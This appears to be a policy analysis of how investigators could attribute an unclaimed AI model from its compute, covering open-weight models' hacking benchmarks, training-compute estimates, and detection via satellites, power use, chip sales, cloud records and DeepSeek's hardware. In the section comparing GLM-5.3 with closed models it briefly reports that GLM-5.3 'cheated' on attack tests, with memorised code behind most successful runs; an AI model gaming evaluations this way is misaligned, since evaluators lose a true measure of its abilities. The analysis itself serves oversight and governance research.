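*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July. On the multi-step attack test "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models had finished in six and seven. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, which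 is running code of its choice on the target. The most capable models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August, came closer. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) conclude in Anthropic's own analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits (programs that use a flaw to attack a system) without human help, as Mythos Preview could five months earlier. In Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, as Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*.

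I would not read that near-tie as parity.

Anthropic sells closed models and competes with Z.ai, and the success rates it measured are so far below those AISI and CAISI measured for the leading models that the set-ups must differ a good deal. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 attack scenarios in tests by the security company Irregular, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open-weight model. However, it also reports that in a separate test, memorised code had helped in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular reviewed.

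A lag of four to seven months matters a good deal for attribution. In May 2026, very few developers could have made an unclaimed model as good as Mythos Preview at building exploits. By September, the possible makers would have included anyone who had downloaded GLM-5.3 and trained it a little further.

The lag doesn't show how much compute the later model took. Among the open models in these tests, only V4-Pro is old enough to appear in Epoch AI's table of May 2026, which puts its training compute at 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. That is about what 1,900 H100s would do in 90 days, and just under the EU's threshold of 10^25. The table has no figure for Opus 4.5, the closed model that V4-Pro matched on the narrow tasks, so it doesn't show how much compute DeepSeek saved.

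### General ability and the compute behind it

Compute figures are easier to find for general ability. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier.

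"Not significantly better" is a lenient standard. Epoch recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark scores, and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher than the closed model in at least 5% of them. If the open model's central estimate had to be higher than the closed model's, the gap would be six months. Epoch adds that the true gap is probably larger still, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed laboratories don't always release their best models.

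CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit that warning. The model scored 98.6% on a public set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 99.5% for Mythos Preview. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which a model rewrites software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview scored 80.1%.

The table combines scores and compute estimates from Epoch's data. The last column again assumes a 90-day run at a third of top speed.

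| Model | Released | Weights | Index | Training compute (FLOP) | H100s for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | closed | 142.0 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 6,400 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | May 2025 | open | 142.2 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 800 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | closed | 147.4 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 96,000 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | closed | 150.0 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 13,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | open | 146.5 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 800 |
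| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | open | 148.2 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 1,100 |

R1 equalled Claude 3.7 Sonnet three months later with an eighth of its compute. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later with about an eleventh of its compute, and scored slightly higher than Grok 4 with little more than a hundredth. Epoch marks its compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 as speculative, and the uncertainty ranges of all three scores overlap. Grok 4's compute also reflects xAI's spending more than what the capability required. Even so, the compute figures would have to be wrong by close to tenfold to erase the difference in the other two comparisons.

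The figures leave out the compute behind any teacher model, but a hidden maker could learn from a teacher too.

### Running on one machine

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a single top gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500, could run small models that matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch thinks the lag in practical use may be somewhat longer, because developers more often tune small models for particular benchmarks. The estimate is over a year old and predates all the models in the hacking tests above.

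Running a model takes much less compute than training one. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B is small enough to run in compressed form on a gaming graphics card, yet Epoch estimates that training it took 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP, more than Kimi K2.5. That would have occupied about 1,400 H100s for 90 days. Finding a capable model on a seized gaming computer therefore shows who could have used it, but almost nothing about how many chips its developer had.

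AISI chose GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro because each was a candidate for the best open-weight model at hacking. AISI's results don't show how much of that skill a model small enough to fit on one GPU would have.

### Biology

Policymakers expected that dangerous biological models might need much less compute than other models. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA and proteins. This was a thousandth of the threshold for other models, probably because a specialised model learns one kind of data and can become good at its task with a far smaller training run, while a general language model learns biology along with everything else.

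About 20 H100s running for 90 days would perform 10^23 FLOP, by the arithmetic used here. Even a threshold that low would have missed AlphaFold, which took only a small fraction of that compute to train. A threshold low enough to include such models would also cover a great many university laboratories, so compute records would hardly narrow the list of possible makers.

Tests of general models add little on this point. CAISI put sensitive biological questions to GLM-5.2, which answered more of them, and in more detail, than American models did. But CAISI did not measure whether the answers were correct, so the result is evidence about the model's safeguards rather than its ability.

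### Capability from compute at run time

A developer can also improve a model's results by using more compute when it runs. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists repeated attempts, longer written reasoning and combining the outputs of several runs as ways to do this. Software that gives the model tools and a memory can also help.

Repeated attempts are the easiest to calculate. If a model succeeds with probability p each time, the attempts are independent, and the user can recognise a success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

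1 − (1 − p)^n

Kimi K3 finished the cyber range "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If the rate is 10%, the model has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 90% chance in 22. A real attacker would do worse, because failed attempts can alert defenders, while the range has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

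The extra compute is tiny compared with that of a training run. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. For a model the size of DeepSeek's R1, that is at most about 7 × 10^18 FLOP, and 22 attempts would take one H100 about three days.

Ansari argues that a capability which needs 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass may need only 10^24 in one that makes up the difference with more compute at run time. That would reduce the chips needed for a 90-day run from about 20,000 to 200. He gives no measurement for this example, and the saving surely varies by task. It should be largest where answers are easy to check, as with an exploit that either works or doesn't.

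Stronger models also benefit from extra run-time compute. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, on a larger set of 96 tasks, each open model still matched the same closed models. Extra tokens let a smaller model do what a larger one did with fewer tokens, but they didn't close the gap when both had the same limit. Investigators estimating an unclaimed model's training compute should therefore give it the same number of tokens and attempts as the known models they compare it with. If they give it more, they might overestimate its training compute and wrongly rule out its real maker.

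### Growth at the frontier

Defenders of compute records point out that new capabilities still come first from developers with enormous resources, and the hacking tests support this. AISI has found closed models ahead since it began tracking hacking ability in 2023, and four closed models finished "The Last Ones" before Kimi K3 did. The jumps of April 2026 came from Anthropic and OpenAI.

It is harder to show that frontier training runs are still growing. Epoch estimates that Grok 4 took about 24 times as much compute as GPT-4 had a little over two years earlier, but that GPT-5 took only about three times as much. Epoch's table has no estimates for closed 2026 models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The best recent figure is an indirect one from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, which reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.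 Those chips also serve users and run experiments, so sales could grow even if training runs had stopped growing.

Open-weight developers are also training on more compute. DeepSeek used 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for V3 in December 2024 and 9.7 × 10^24 for V4-Pro sixteen months later. Although the compute needed for a fixed capability was falling, DeepSeek nearly tripled its training compute to keep up with advancing frontier models.

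### Less compute, and few enough chips to hide

The comparisons above support the claim that later developers reach a known level of general ability with far less compute, around a tenth as much within half a year. The open models clearly reach a given level of hacking ability later, but most of the compute figures are missing, so the reduction in compute for hacking is inferred from general ability.

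The evidence gives much less support to the claim that someone could train such a model on few enough chips to go unnoticed. Training the open models in the table took the equivalent of 800 to 1,100 H100s running for 90 days, and V4-Pro took about 1,900. These counts are below the 10,000 or so at which Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to become difficult, so a satellite search might well miss a building with only enough chips for the final run. But the chips would still be worth tens of millions of dollars, or the developer would have a large cloud bill if it rented them. DeepSeek and Moonshot also used larger clusters than this minimum, and the counts leave out experiments and failed attempts.

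The makers of all these models announced them, and Z.ai is a listed company, though its revenue in 2025 was only $105 million. This is weak reassurance about secret projects, because Epoch can only list models that somebody has released. By these figures, copying such a model from scratch still took on the order of a thousand chips in early 2026, which many companies could rent but few individuals could. Someone who starts from GLM-5.3's published weights needs only enough chips for the changes they want to make.

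## The chips, electricity and cloud records that a smaller run leaves

A training run needs chips, a building with enough power, and either a chip seller or a cloud provider. Each can leave a record, but a smaller run leaves less noticeable records and resembles more kinds of ordinary business. The example below starts with a run of 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, and shrinks it as the compute needed for the same capability falls.

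### From FLOP to chips, power and rent

Training never gets close to a chip's top speed. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that pre-training achieves 15–35% of it. They put the top speed of an H100-class chip at 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so the upper end of their range is about 3.5 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second. Over 90 days, one chip then performs about 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP, and the run needs

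10^25 ÷ (2.7 × 10^21) ≈ 3,700 chips

The earlier tables gave about 2,000 for the same run because they assumed 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast. At 15% of top speed in 16-bit arithmetic, the figure would be 8,700. Investigators rarely know which figure applies to a hidden maker, so they should use the smallest when trying to clear a suspect.

An H100 draws 700 watts, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Doubling that to 1.4 kilowatts to cover the rest of the server, the network and the cooling gives about 5 megawatts for 3,700 chips. Scher and Thiergart use about 1.2 kilowatts per chip and Koopmanschap and Barten use 1, so the true figure could be somewhat lower.

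The table shows this first run and what the same capability would take two years later, at three yearly rates of decline in compute from the range of published estimates. The rent is based on Denain and Wu's assumption of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | H100s for 90 days | Power | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 3,700 | 5 MW | $12–24 million |
| 3-fold, after two years | 410 | 0.6 MW | $1.3–2.7 million |
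| 10-fold, after two years | 37 | 50 kW | $120,000–240,000 |
| 60-fold, after two years | 1 | 1.4 kW | $3,000–6,500 |

This calculation rests on the same assumptions as the lag formula and is not a forecast. It also ignores memory limits. A model with tens of billions of weights would not fit on one H100 during training, so its maker would need several chips even if the run took few FLOP.

However, Scher and Thiergart cite a gain in chips' performance per watt of about 1.6-fold a year, so a maker who bought up-to-date chips would need about 0.2 megawatts instead of the 0.6 in the second row.

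### Satellite and thermal images

Most public evidence on how small a data centre satellites can detect comes from one study, in which Joshua Clymer built a program to classify satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The 5-megawatt run in the table falls between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, a range in which the sample had no sites.

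There is a physical reason to expect a detection limit near 10 megawatts. A site of that size usually sheds its heat through cooling towers or large chiller plants, which are economical only above 5 to 10 megawatts. The building can be as small as about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual enough to attract attention. A 1-megawatt site can use air-cooled chillers, long boxes that many other buildings also have on a roof or concrete pad. A 100-kilowatt site fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

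Koopmanschap and Barten accept that someone who tried harder might detect smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have abilities not shown in public research. Aircraft and drones can take much sharper pictures, but they also photograph only the outside of a building and need access to the airspace.

Epoch AI's public survey, *AI data centers*, works at a much larger scale. In September 2026 it covered 86 sites, each with about half a percent of the world's AI computing capacity on average. Epoch AI warns in its *Methodology* that it can miss sites below 100 megawatts and that these could add up to a significant amount of compute. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, a 100-megawatt site could hold about 70,000 H100s, nearly 20 times as many as the first run needs. Large sites can also be hard to detect. Amazon's standard data centre can house tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips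 but has no obvious cooling fans outside.

Heat images can help show whether a site is running. In December 2025 the satellite company SatVu (2025) released one of a data centre in Rockdale, Texas, at 3.5-metre resolution, in which the cooling systems and substations stand out. The site belongs to a bitcoin-mining company. Bitcoin mines, like AI data centres, turn large amounts of electricity into heat, so such an image shows activity but not what the machines are computing.

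### Electricity records

Utilities could look for a load that stays high and steady around the clock, since most commercial buildings use much less power at night. The table lists the ordinary users whose load Koopmanschap and Barten think would look similar.

| Size of site | Ordinary users with a similar load |
|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s, 10 MW | cryptocurrency mines, smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, large hospital and university campuses |
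| 1,000 H100s, 1 MW | large hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold-storage warehouses, telecom offices |
| 100 H100s, 100 kW | mid-sized businesses with refrigeration, telecom equipment or round-the-clock work |

Even a 10-megawatt load is only a reason to look more closely, because many facilities draw that much power. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres of all kinds exceed 10 megawatts worldwide, and American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, some of which draw up to 500 megawatts. An estimated 10,000 to 30,000 data centres exceed 100 kilowatts, and the United States alone has millions of customers with a load of around that size. The 37-chip run in the example would use only about 50 kilowatts.

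A cluster of 5,000 H100s draws 6 megawatts, which Scher and Thiergart compare to the power used by 5,500 American homes. They think this is too little power to help find secret data centres. By the same comparison, the 37-chip run uses as much power as about 40 homes.

Larger sites leave more records. They generally need a substation, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes that transmission lines for very large loads are visible even in public satellite images. Epoch AI relies heavily on air-quality permits, which data centres normally need because their backup diesel generators pollute. The permits list the generators and their capacity, and often the site's owner. A site that generates its own electricity may not appear in a utility's records, but it still needs a permit if it uses gas turbines.

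Electricity records are more useful once investigators have an address. A 50-kilowatt rise in power use that began in March and ended in June would be weak evidence by itself, but investigators could compare those dates with the dates of the model's latest training data and first appearance. They would need the utility's cooperation, which they may not get if the suspect is a foreign state.

### Chip sales

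Heat and electricity use fall as a training run shrinks, but a sales record can cover even a single chip. This is one reason to track chips from the factory, an approach Scher and Thiergart defend, instead of searching for hidden buildings.

- Secret sites are hard to find. Clusters of about 5,000 chips could already matter, and a state that had the chips could probably hide each cluster.
- Chips are closer to what an agreement would regulate. More than 80% of data-centre electricity went to work other than AI, by a 2024 estimate, so inspectors who visited every medium-sized data centre would mostly find buildings without AI chips. Some of those buildings run classified government networks, and their owners would resist inspection.
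- The supply chain is narrow. Fewer than 20 factories make advanced AI chips, and other stages of production also depend on very few companies.

Scher and Thiergart would still monitor the construction of data centres, and think this could be enough for domestic regulation, where developers are less determined to hide. They are mainly concerned about a state willing to spend billions of dollars on evasion.

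Koopmanschap and Barten agree that chip tracking does not stop working at any particular cluster size, though they expect small numbers of chips to become easier to divert, for example during transport. However, they are describing a future system that would follow every new chip, and today's sales records have large gaps. Of the 4.5 million chips that remain untraced in Epoch AI's count, Epoch attributes about 1.1 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Any 410 of these untraced chips would be enough for the second run in the example.

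Smuggling widens the gap, as Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported in September 2026 that trade data are consistent with more than $3 billion of chips reaching China illegally through Malaysia. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, that is about 100,000 chips, enough for 27 runs of the first size or more than 240 of the second. Nvidia's and TSMC's customer lists also omit chips that China makes for itself. These are a small part of the world's total, as the report expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, but they far outnumber the 410 chips needed for a run of the second size.

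The cluster size at which tracking starts matters as much as the quality of the tracking. Koopmanschap and Barten compared the limits in several proposed international agreements. The strictest, from a proposal that Scher co-wrote, would monitor clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s. That would cover the 37-chip run but not a one-chip run. No government enforces a limit this strict. Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis does not cover gaming cards, which might do the work of a few data-centre chips.

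### Cloud customers and undeclared runs

A developer that rents chips leaves records with the cloud provider. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study by outside experts for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, considers how regulators could use such records to find undeclared training runs. One option is to require providers to check the identity of customers who rent more than a set amount of compute, much as banks do to prevent money laundering.

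The simplest sign of a large training run is a customer using tens of thousands of AI chips, joined by a fast network, for a substantial period. None of the runs in the example comes near that scale. Renting 410 linked chips for three months costs one to three million dollars, which is a lot for a university laboratory but unremarkable for an AI company. Renting 37 costs about what a company might pay for one or two engineers. The provider could still look up a customer if investigators named one, but a search for everyone who had rented 37 linked chips would probably return far too many customers.

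The American rule of November 2026 on remote access sets a licensing threshold of about 750 H100s. That would cover the first run, if the customer came from one of the listed countries, but not the second. Covering 37-chip runs as well would require a threshold about 20 times lower, and providers would have to check many more customers.

The study also proposes a map of large computing clusters and their owners, which regulators could build from company announcements, compulsory reports, chip sellers' records and, as a last resort, satellite images. Its model is the 2023 American executive order, since revoked, which required companies to report clusters capable of more than 10^20 FLOP per second. That is about 50,000 H100s in 8-bit arithmetic, 14 times as many as the first run uses. The study says mapping is easier because relatively few organisations have clusters big enough for training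 runs above the EU threshold. But if renting 3,700 chips for $12–24 million is enough, the number of organisations that could do it is not that small.

A developer could also split a run among several sites or cloud providers. But Seferis and Fist (2026) conclude in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible* that, under realistic assumptions about providers' capabilities, detection is "probably both feasible and practical".

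Employees can also reveal a training run, even one too small to show up in any power record, though Koopmanschap and Barten observe that smaller sites employ fewer people and have a lower public profile. *Training Compute Thresholds* recommends protecting whistleblowers at both developers and cloud providers, and EU law already gives some protection to people who report breaches of the AI Act.

### Checking a declared run

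Verification is easier when a developer has already stated how much compute it used. *Training Compute Thresholds* recommends that regulators ask for two estimates, one based on the hardware and one on the model itself, and compare them. They could add a third from energy use. For the first run in the example, the three calculations might look like this:

- 3,700 chips × 90 days × 3.5 × 10^14 FLOP per second ≈ 10^25 FLOP
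- 6 × 100 billion weights × 17 trillion tokens ≈ 10^25 FLOP
- 11 gigawatt-hours ÷ 1.4 kilowatts = 7.9 million chip-hours, which at the same speed is again about 10^25 FLOP

Honest estimates by the first two methods can differ by up to a factor of two, so a small gap does not show that a developer has broken the rules. The study suggests treating a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of a violation. A developer who used somewhat more than 10^25 FLOP could therefore report somewhat less without being flagged. A more serious weakness is that all three sets of figures come from the developer, who could pass by inventing a consistent set.

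The cloud provider's records are a more independent check. The provider knows which chips the customer rented and for how long, and multiplying these by the chips' speed gives an upper limit on the compute used in the training run, since the customer may have used the chips for other work or left some idle. The check is weaker when the developer and the cloud provider belong to the same company, as at Google. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so European regulators would need foreign cooperation to make providers hand over records. The study suggests that developers instead voluntarily ask their providers for the data, as proof that they have followed the rules.

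The study suggests estimating compute from test scores to spot-check models that developers say are well below the threshold. This method needs no confidential records but gives misleading results for distilled models.

Under the AI Act, makers of general-purpose models must document the compute, training time and energy used, even for models below the threshold, and show the documents to the authorities on request. The study recommends that developers above the threshold notify regulators once they have committed the resources for pre-training, typically a few days to two weeks before it begins. By then they should know the number and type of chips, the speed they expect to achieve and the planned duration. For attribution, a file written before the run would be more convincing than one written after the developer was accused of making a dangerous model. A maker trying to stay hidden would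 have filed nothing, but a company trying to clear its name could point to records that others could check against chip-hours and electricity bills.

### What open models disclose about their chips

Public documentation often doesn't even identify the type of chip used to train a model. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) examined about 4,000 of the most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the website where many developers publish open models. An automated system searched each model's description page and any linked research paper or code for signs of the training hardware. It found none for more than 40% of the models. Of 3,876 models, 1,581 had signs of Nvidia chips.

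This probably overstates how much investigators could learn from the rest. The system counted CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, as strong evidence, but a mention of CUDA may come from instructions for running a model and not from its training. Even a correct match identifies only the brand of the chips, not how many the developer used, who owned them or where they were. An investigator could perhaps use the brand to test a developer's account, for example if a company claimed to have trained only on Huawei chips but had published training code written for Nvidia's.

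Disclosure is no better for closed models. Ríos and colleagues note that Epoch AI's database of notable models lists the training hardware for only 38% of the closed ones, and some of those entries come from sources other than the developer. Some information appears only in Chinese-language announcements. Many news reports have said that DeepSeek trains on Huawei's Ascend chips, but DeepSeek's model descriptions and technical reports don't mention it.

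The chips that run a model can affect its answers, because different hardware adds numbers in a different order and rounds them differently. Ríos and colleagues cite work that uses these differences to identify the hardware behind a service. That could help investigators identify who is running an unclaimed model, but it gives no direct evidence of where the model was trained. They also cite a test in which the accuracy of Z.ai's GLM-4.6 on science questions ranged from roughly 0% to 85%, depending on which company served it. Investigators who estimate training compute from test scores should therefore run the unclaimed model themselves, on a set-up they have checked.

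### Compute beyond the final run

The usual response to these shrinking records is that the final run uses only a small part of a laboratory's compute. Before that run, developers test ideas at several scales, generate training data and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu estimated how much of this work three companies did. Two of them, MiniMax and Z.ai, had published their research spending to list their shares in Hong Kong. The last column roughly converts each company's yearly spending into chip-hours, at $1.50 to $3.00 each.

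| Company | Period | Spending on research compute | Share spent on final runs | Chips that this would rent all year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 190,000–380,000 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 5,400–10,700 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 8,200–16,400 |

If the same shares applied to the 410-chip run, its maker would have used four to ten times as much compute in total, the equivalent of 450 to 1,050 chips running for a year. The work around the 37-chip run would add up to perhaps 40 to 95 chips for a year. The extra compute makes the maker easier to find, though not by satellite. MiniMax uses only cloud services for its research, and Z.ai relies mainly on outside providers. The evidence would mostly be bills and customer accounts for many small jobs, run in buildings shared with other customers.

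The percentages are rough. They are shares of spending, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost could have been anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's estimated share falls to 12.2%.

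Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs, because latecomers can skip some experiments. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to show whether it holds generally. Epoch AI concludes elsewhere that companies like these still spend much more on experiments than on final runs. But MiniMax and Z.ai were trying to build competitive general models and release new versions regularly, so the fourfold to tenfold multiple may not apply to someone who copies one dangerous ability from a published recipe.

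Serving users takes up about half of OpenAI's compute, but a maker that kept its model secret would have no public to serve.

A small run is harder to notice at the largest laboratories because of all their other work. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025. The first run in the example, with 3,700 chips, would take about 0.2% of that for three months, and the 410-chip run about 0.02%. Neither would show up in the company's total power use or chip purchases. Investigators would need OpenAI's internal job logs, or someone who had worked on the run.

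## Reconstructing the hardware behind DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models

Outsiders cannot see the job logs of DeepSeek or Moonshot, the two Chinese developers whose chips have caused the most argument. Investigators have tried to work out the hardware from the companies' own figures, from what American officials and unnamed sources have told reporters and, since November 2026, from the weights that both companies publish. They already know who made these models, so they are testing the companies' accounts of their chips. But the newest method, which looks for traces of the hardware in the weights, would work just as well on weights that nobody had claimed.

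### DeepSeek's account of V3

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and disclosed that it had trained the model on 2,048 H800s, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek launches 1.6 trillion parameter V4 on Huawei chips*. It reported 2.788 million chip-hours for the final run, or about 57 days on that cluster. DeepSeek put the cost at $5.6 million, or about $2 per chip-hour, which is a normal rental price under Denain and Wu's assumptions. Shah (2025), in *Moonshot debuts Kimi K2 Thinking, Claims to surpass GPT-5 in agentic AI*, contrasts the $5.6 million with the billions that OpenAI has spent.

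The size of the model allows a rough check. V3 uses 37 billion of its weights for each token, and DeepSeek reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the run took about

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

which agrees with Epoch AI's figure. Spread over 2,048 chips and 57 days, this is 3.3 × 10^14 FLOP per second for each chip. The H800 has slower links between chips than the H100 but does this arithmetic about as fast, so DeepSeek would have reached 33% of the top speed in 16-bit arithmetic, which is within Denain and Wu's range. DeepSeek also did much of the training in the faster 8-bit arithmetic, so the claim doesn't require any unusual efficiency.

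The research group Unemployment Labs did a similar calculation in *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* and got 2,000 to 2,500 chips, close to the disclosed 2,048. That range fits a run of six to eight weeks at 35% of the chips' top 16-bit speed. If the run had lasted 90 days, about 1,200 chips would have been enough. The calculation therefore supports the number of chip-hours much better than the number of chips, and an investigator who doesn't know how long a run lasted can't work out a chip count like 2,048.

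DeepSeek's chip-hours for V3 also provide a test of the minimum estimates in the earlier tables. Those estimates are based on chips running at a third of their top 8-bit speed, which for V3 would mean 640 chips for 90 days. DeepSeek's chip-hours are equivalent to 1,300 chips running for the same period. The estimate should be too low because it is a minimum, and it was low by a factor of two.

Most of the inputs still come from DeepSeek. Anyone can count the weights that V3 uses per token, because DeepSeek published them, but outsiders have to rely on the company's figures for training tokens and chip-hours. If DeepSeek had used twice as many tokens and chips as it reported, its figures would have been just as consistent with each other.

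Outsiders have mostly disputed other things, such as the cost, since $5.6 million covers only the final run. If DeepSeek divided its research spending the way the three companies studied by Denain and Wu did, the total would have been $25–58 million. Buying 2,048 chips at $30,000 each would have cost about $60 million. A US government advisory has also criticised the $5.6 million figure.

It is also unclear how many chips DeepSeek had, and which types. UTS's *DeepSeek* repeats estimates from MIT Technology Review that the company had stockpiled between 10,000 and 50,000 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, before the US export ban. According to 3DTested's *Chinese AI firm DeepSeek reportedly using shell companies*, a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had tried to get around the controls through shell companies, and the same report alleged that it had obtained H100s after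 the ban. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had lawfully acquired H800s. None of this contradicts the figure of 2,048 chips, because a company can own 20,000 chips and use a tenth of them for one run.

Some support for DeepSeek's account came from a critic, John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China. In January 2026 he complained that Nvidia had helped DeepSeek get around its shortage of good chips. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) reports that his letter cited records in which Nvidia credited the performance of R1, which DeepSeek built on top of V3, to "an optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks and hardware" for the H800. Few proposals mention a chip maker's support files as compute records, but they can tie a chip type to a particular model, which sales records can't do.

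### Allegations about Blackwell chips

Nvidia's Blackwell chips are faster than its previous Hopper generation, which includes the H100, H800 and H200, and American rules bar their shipment to China without a licence. Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* cites a December 2025 report by the technology news site The Information that DeepSeek had acquired about 2,000 Blackwells. The Information's sources described shell companies that bought whole data centres' worth of servers in Southeast Asia and let inspectors confirm the installation. Smugglers then took the racks apart and carried the servers into China in suitcases, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries far-fetched reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports*. Nvidia called such reports far-fetched. If the story is true, the sales records and the inspection report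 were accurate when written, and both would have cleared DeepSeek.

Two months later, Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) reported that an unnamed senior Trump administration official had supported part of this account, claiming that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwells, probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official would not say how the government knew or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips, but expected DeepSeek to remove the technical indicators that might reveal its use of American chips. Nvidia declined to comment and DeepSeek did not respond. The Chinese embassy objected to the politicisation of trade and technology but did not address the claim.

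DeepSeek released that model, V4, in April 2026 in two sizes. Press accounts disagreed about the hardware used to train it. Tom's Hardware wrote that DeepSeek had trained V4 on Huawei's Ascend chips. But according to 4o4-ai's summary of an article in The Register, DeepSeek's paper mentions Huawei only as one of two platforms on which the company validated a method of splitting up the work. The Register took this to mean that DeepSeek used Huawei's chips to run the model and perhaps for some post-training. The South China Morning Post reported that Huawei's engineers described adapting their chips to run V4, and that leading Chinese models still depend on American chips for training. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, which covers six companies including DeepSeek and Moonshot, also concludes that they still rely on Nvidia while exploring domestic alternatives.

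The size of V4 doesn't settle the question. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's paper, gives the weights used per token and the number of training tokens for both models. With the same formula as before:

| Model | Weights used per token | Training tokens | FLOP | Time on V3's 2,048 H800s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 43 days |
| V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 167 days |

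The last column assumes that each chip would run at the speed it reached for V3. DeepSeek could have pre-trained V4-Flash on its old cluster in about six weeks. V4-Pro would have taken the same cluster five and a half months, which is slow but possible, and adding H800s would have shortened the run. The amount of compute behind V4 is therefore not evidence that DeepSeek used Blackwell chips.

V4's number format is weak evidence of which chips DeepSeek used, though some observers relied on it. DeepSeek released part of V4's weights in a 4-bit format, and Blackwell chips can speed up 4-bit arithmetic while Hopper chips can't. But Hopper chips can still store weights in 4 bits, as 4o4-ai explains, which saves memory and leaves less data to move. According to DeepSeek's paper, the 4-bit training took place in the post-training stage, and multiplying a 4-bit number by an 8-bit one is currently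 no faster, at peak, than multiplying two 8-bit ones. LMSYS (2026), which develops software for running models, describes the format as a way to serve V4 efficiently and lists Hopper, AMD and other chips among the hardware that its software supports. A developer might choose the format just because it makes the finished model cheaper to run.

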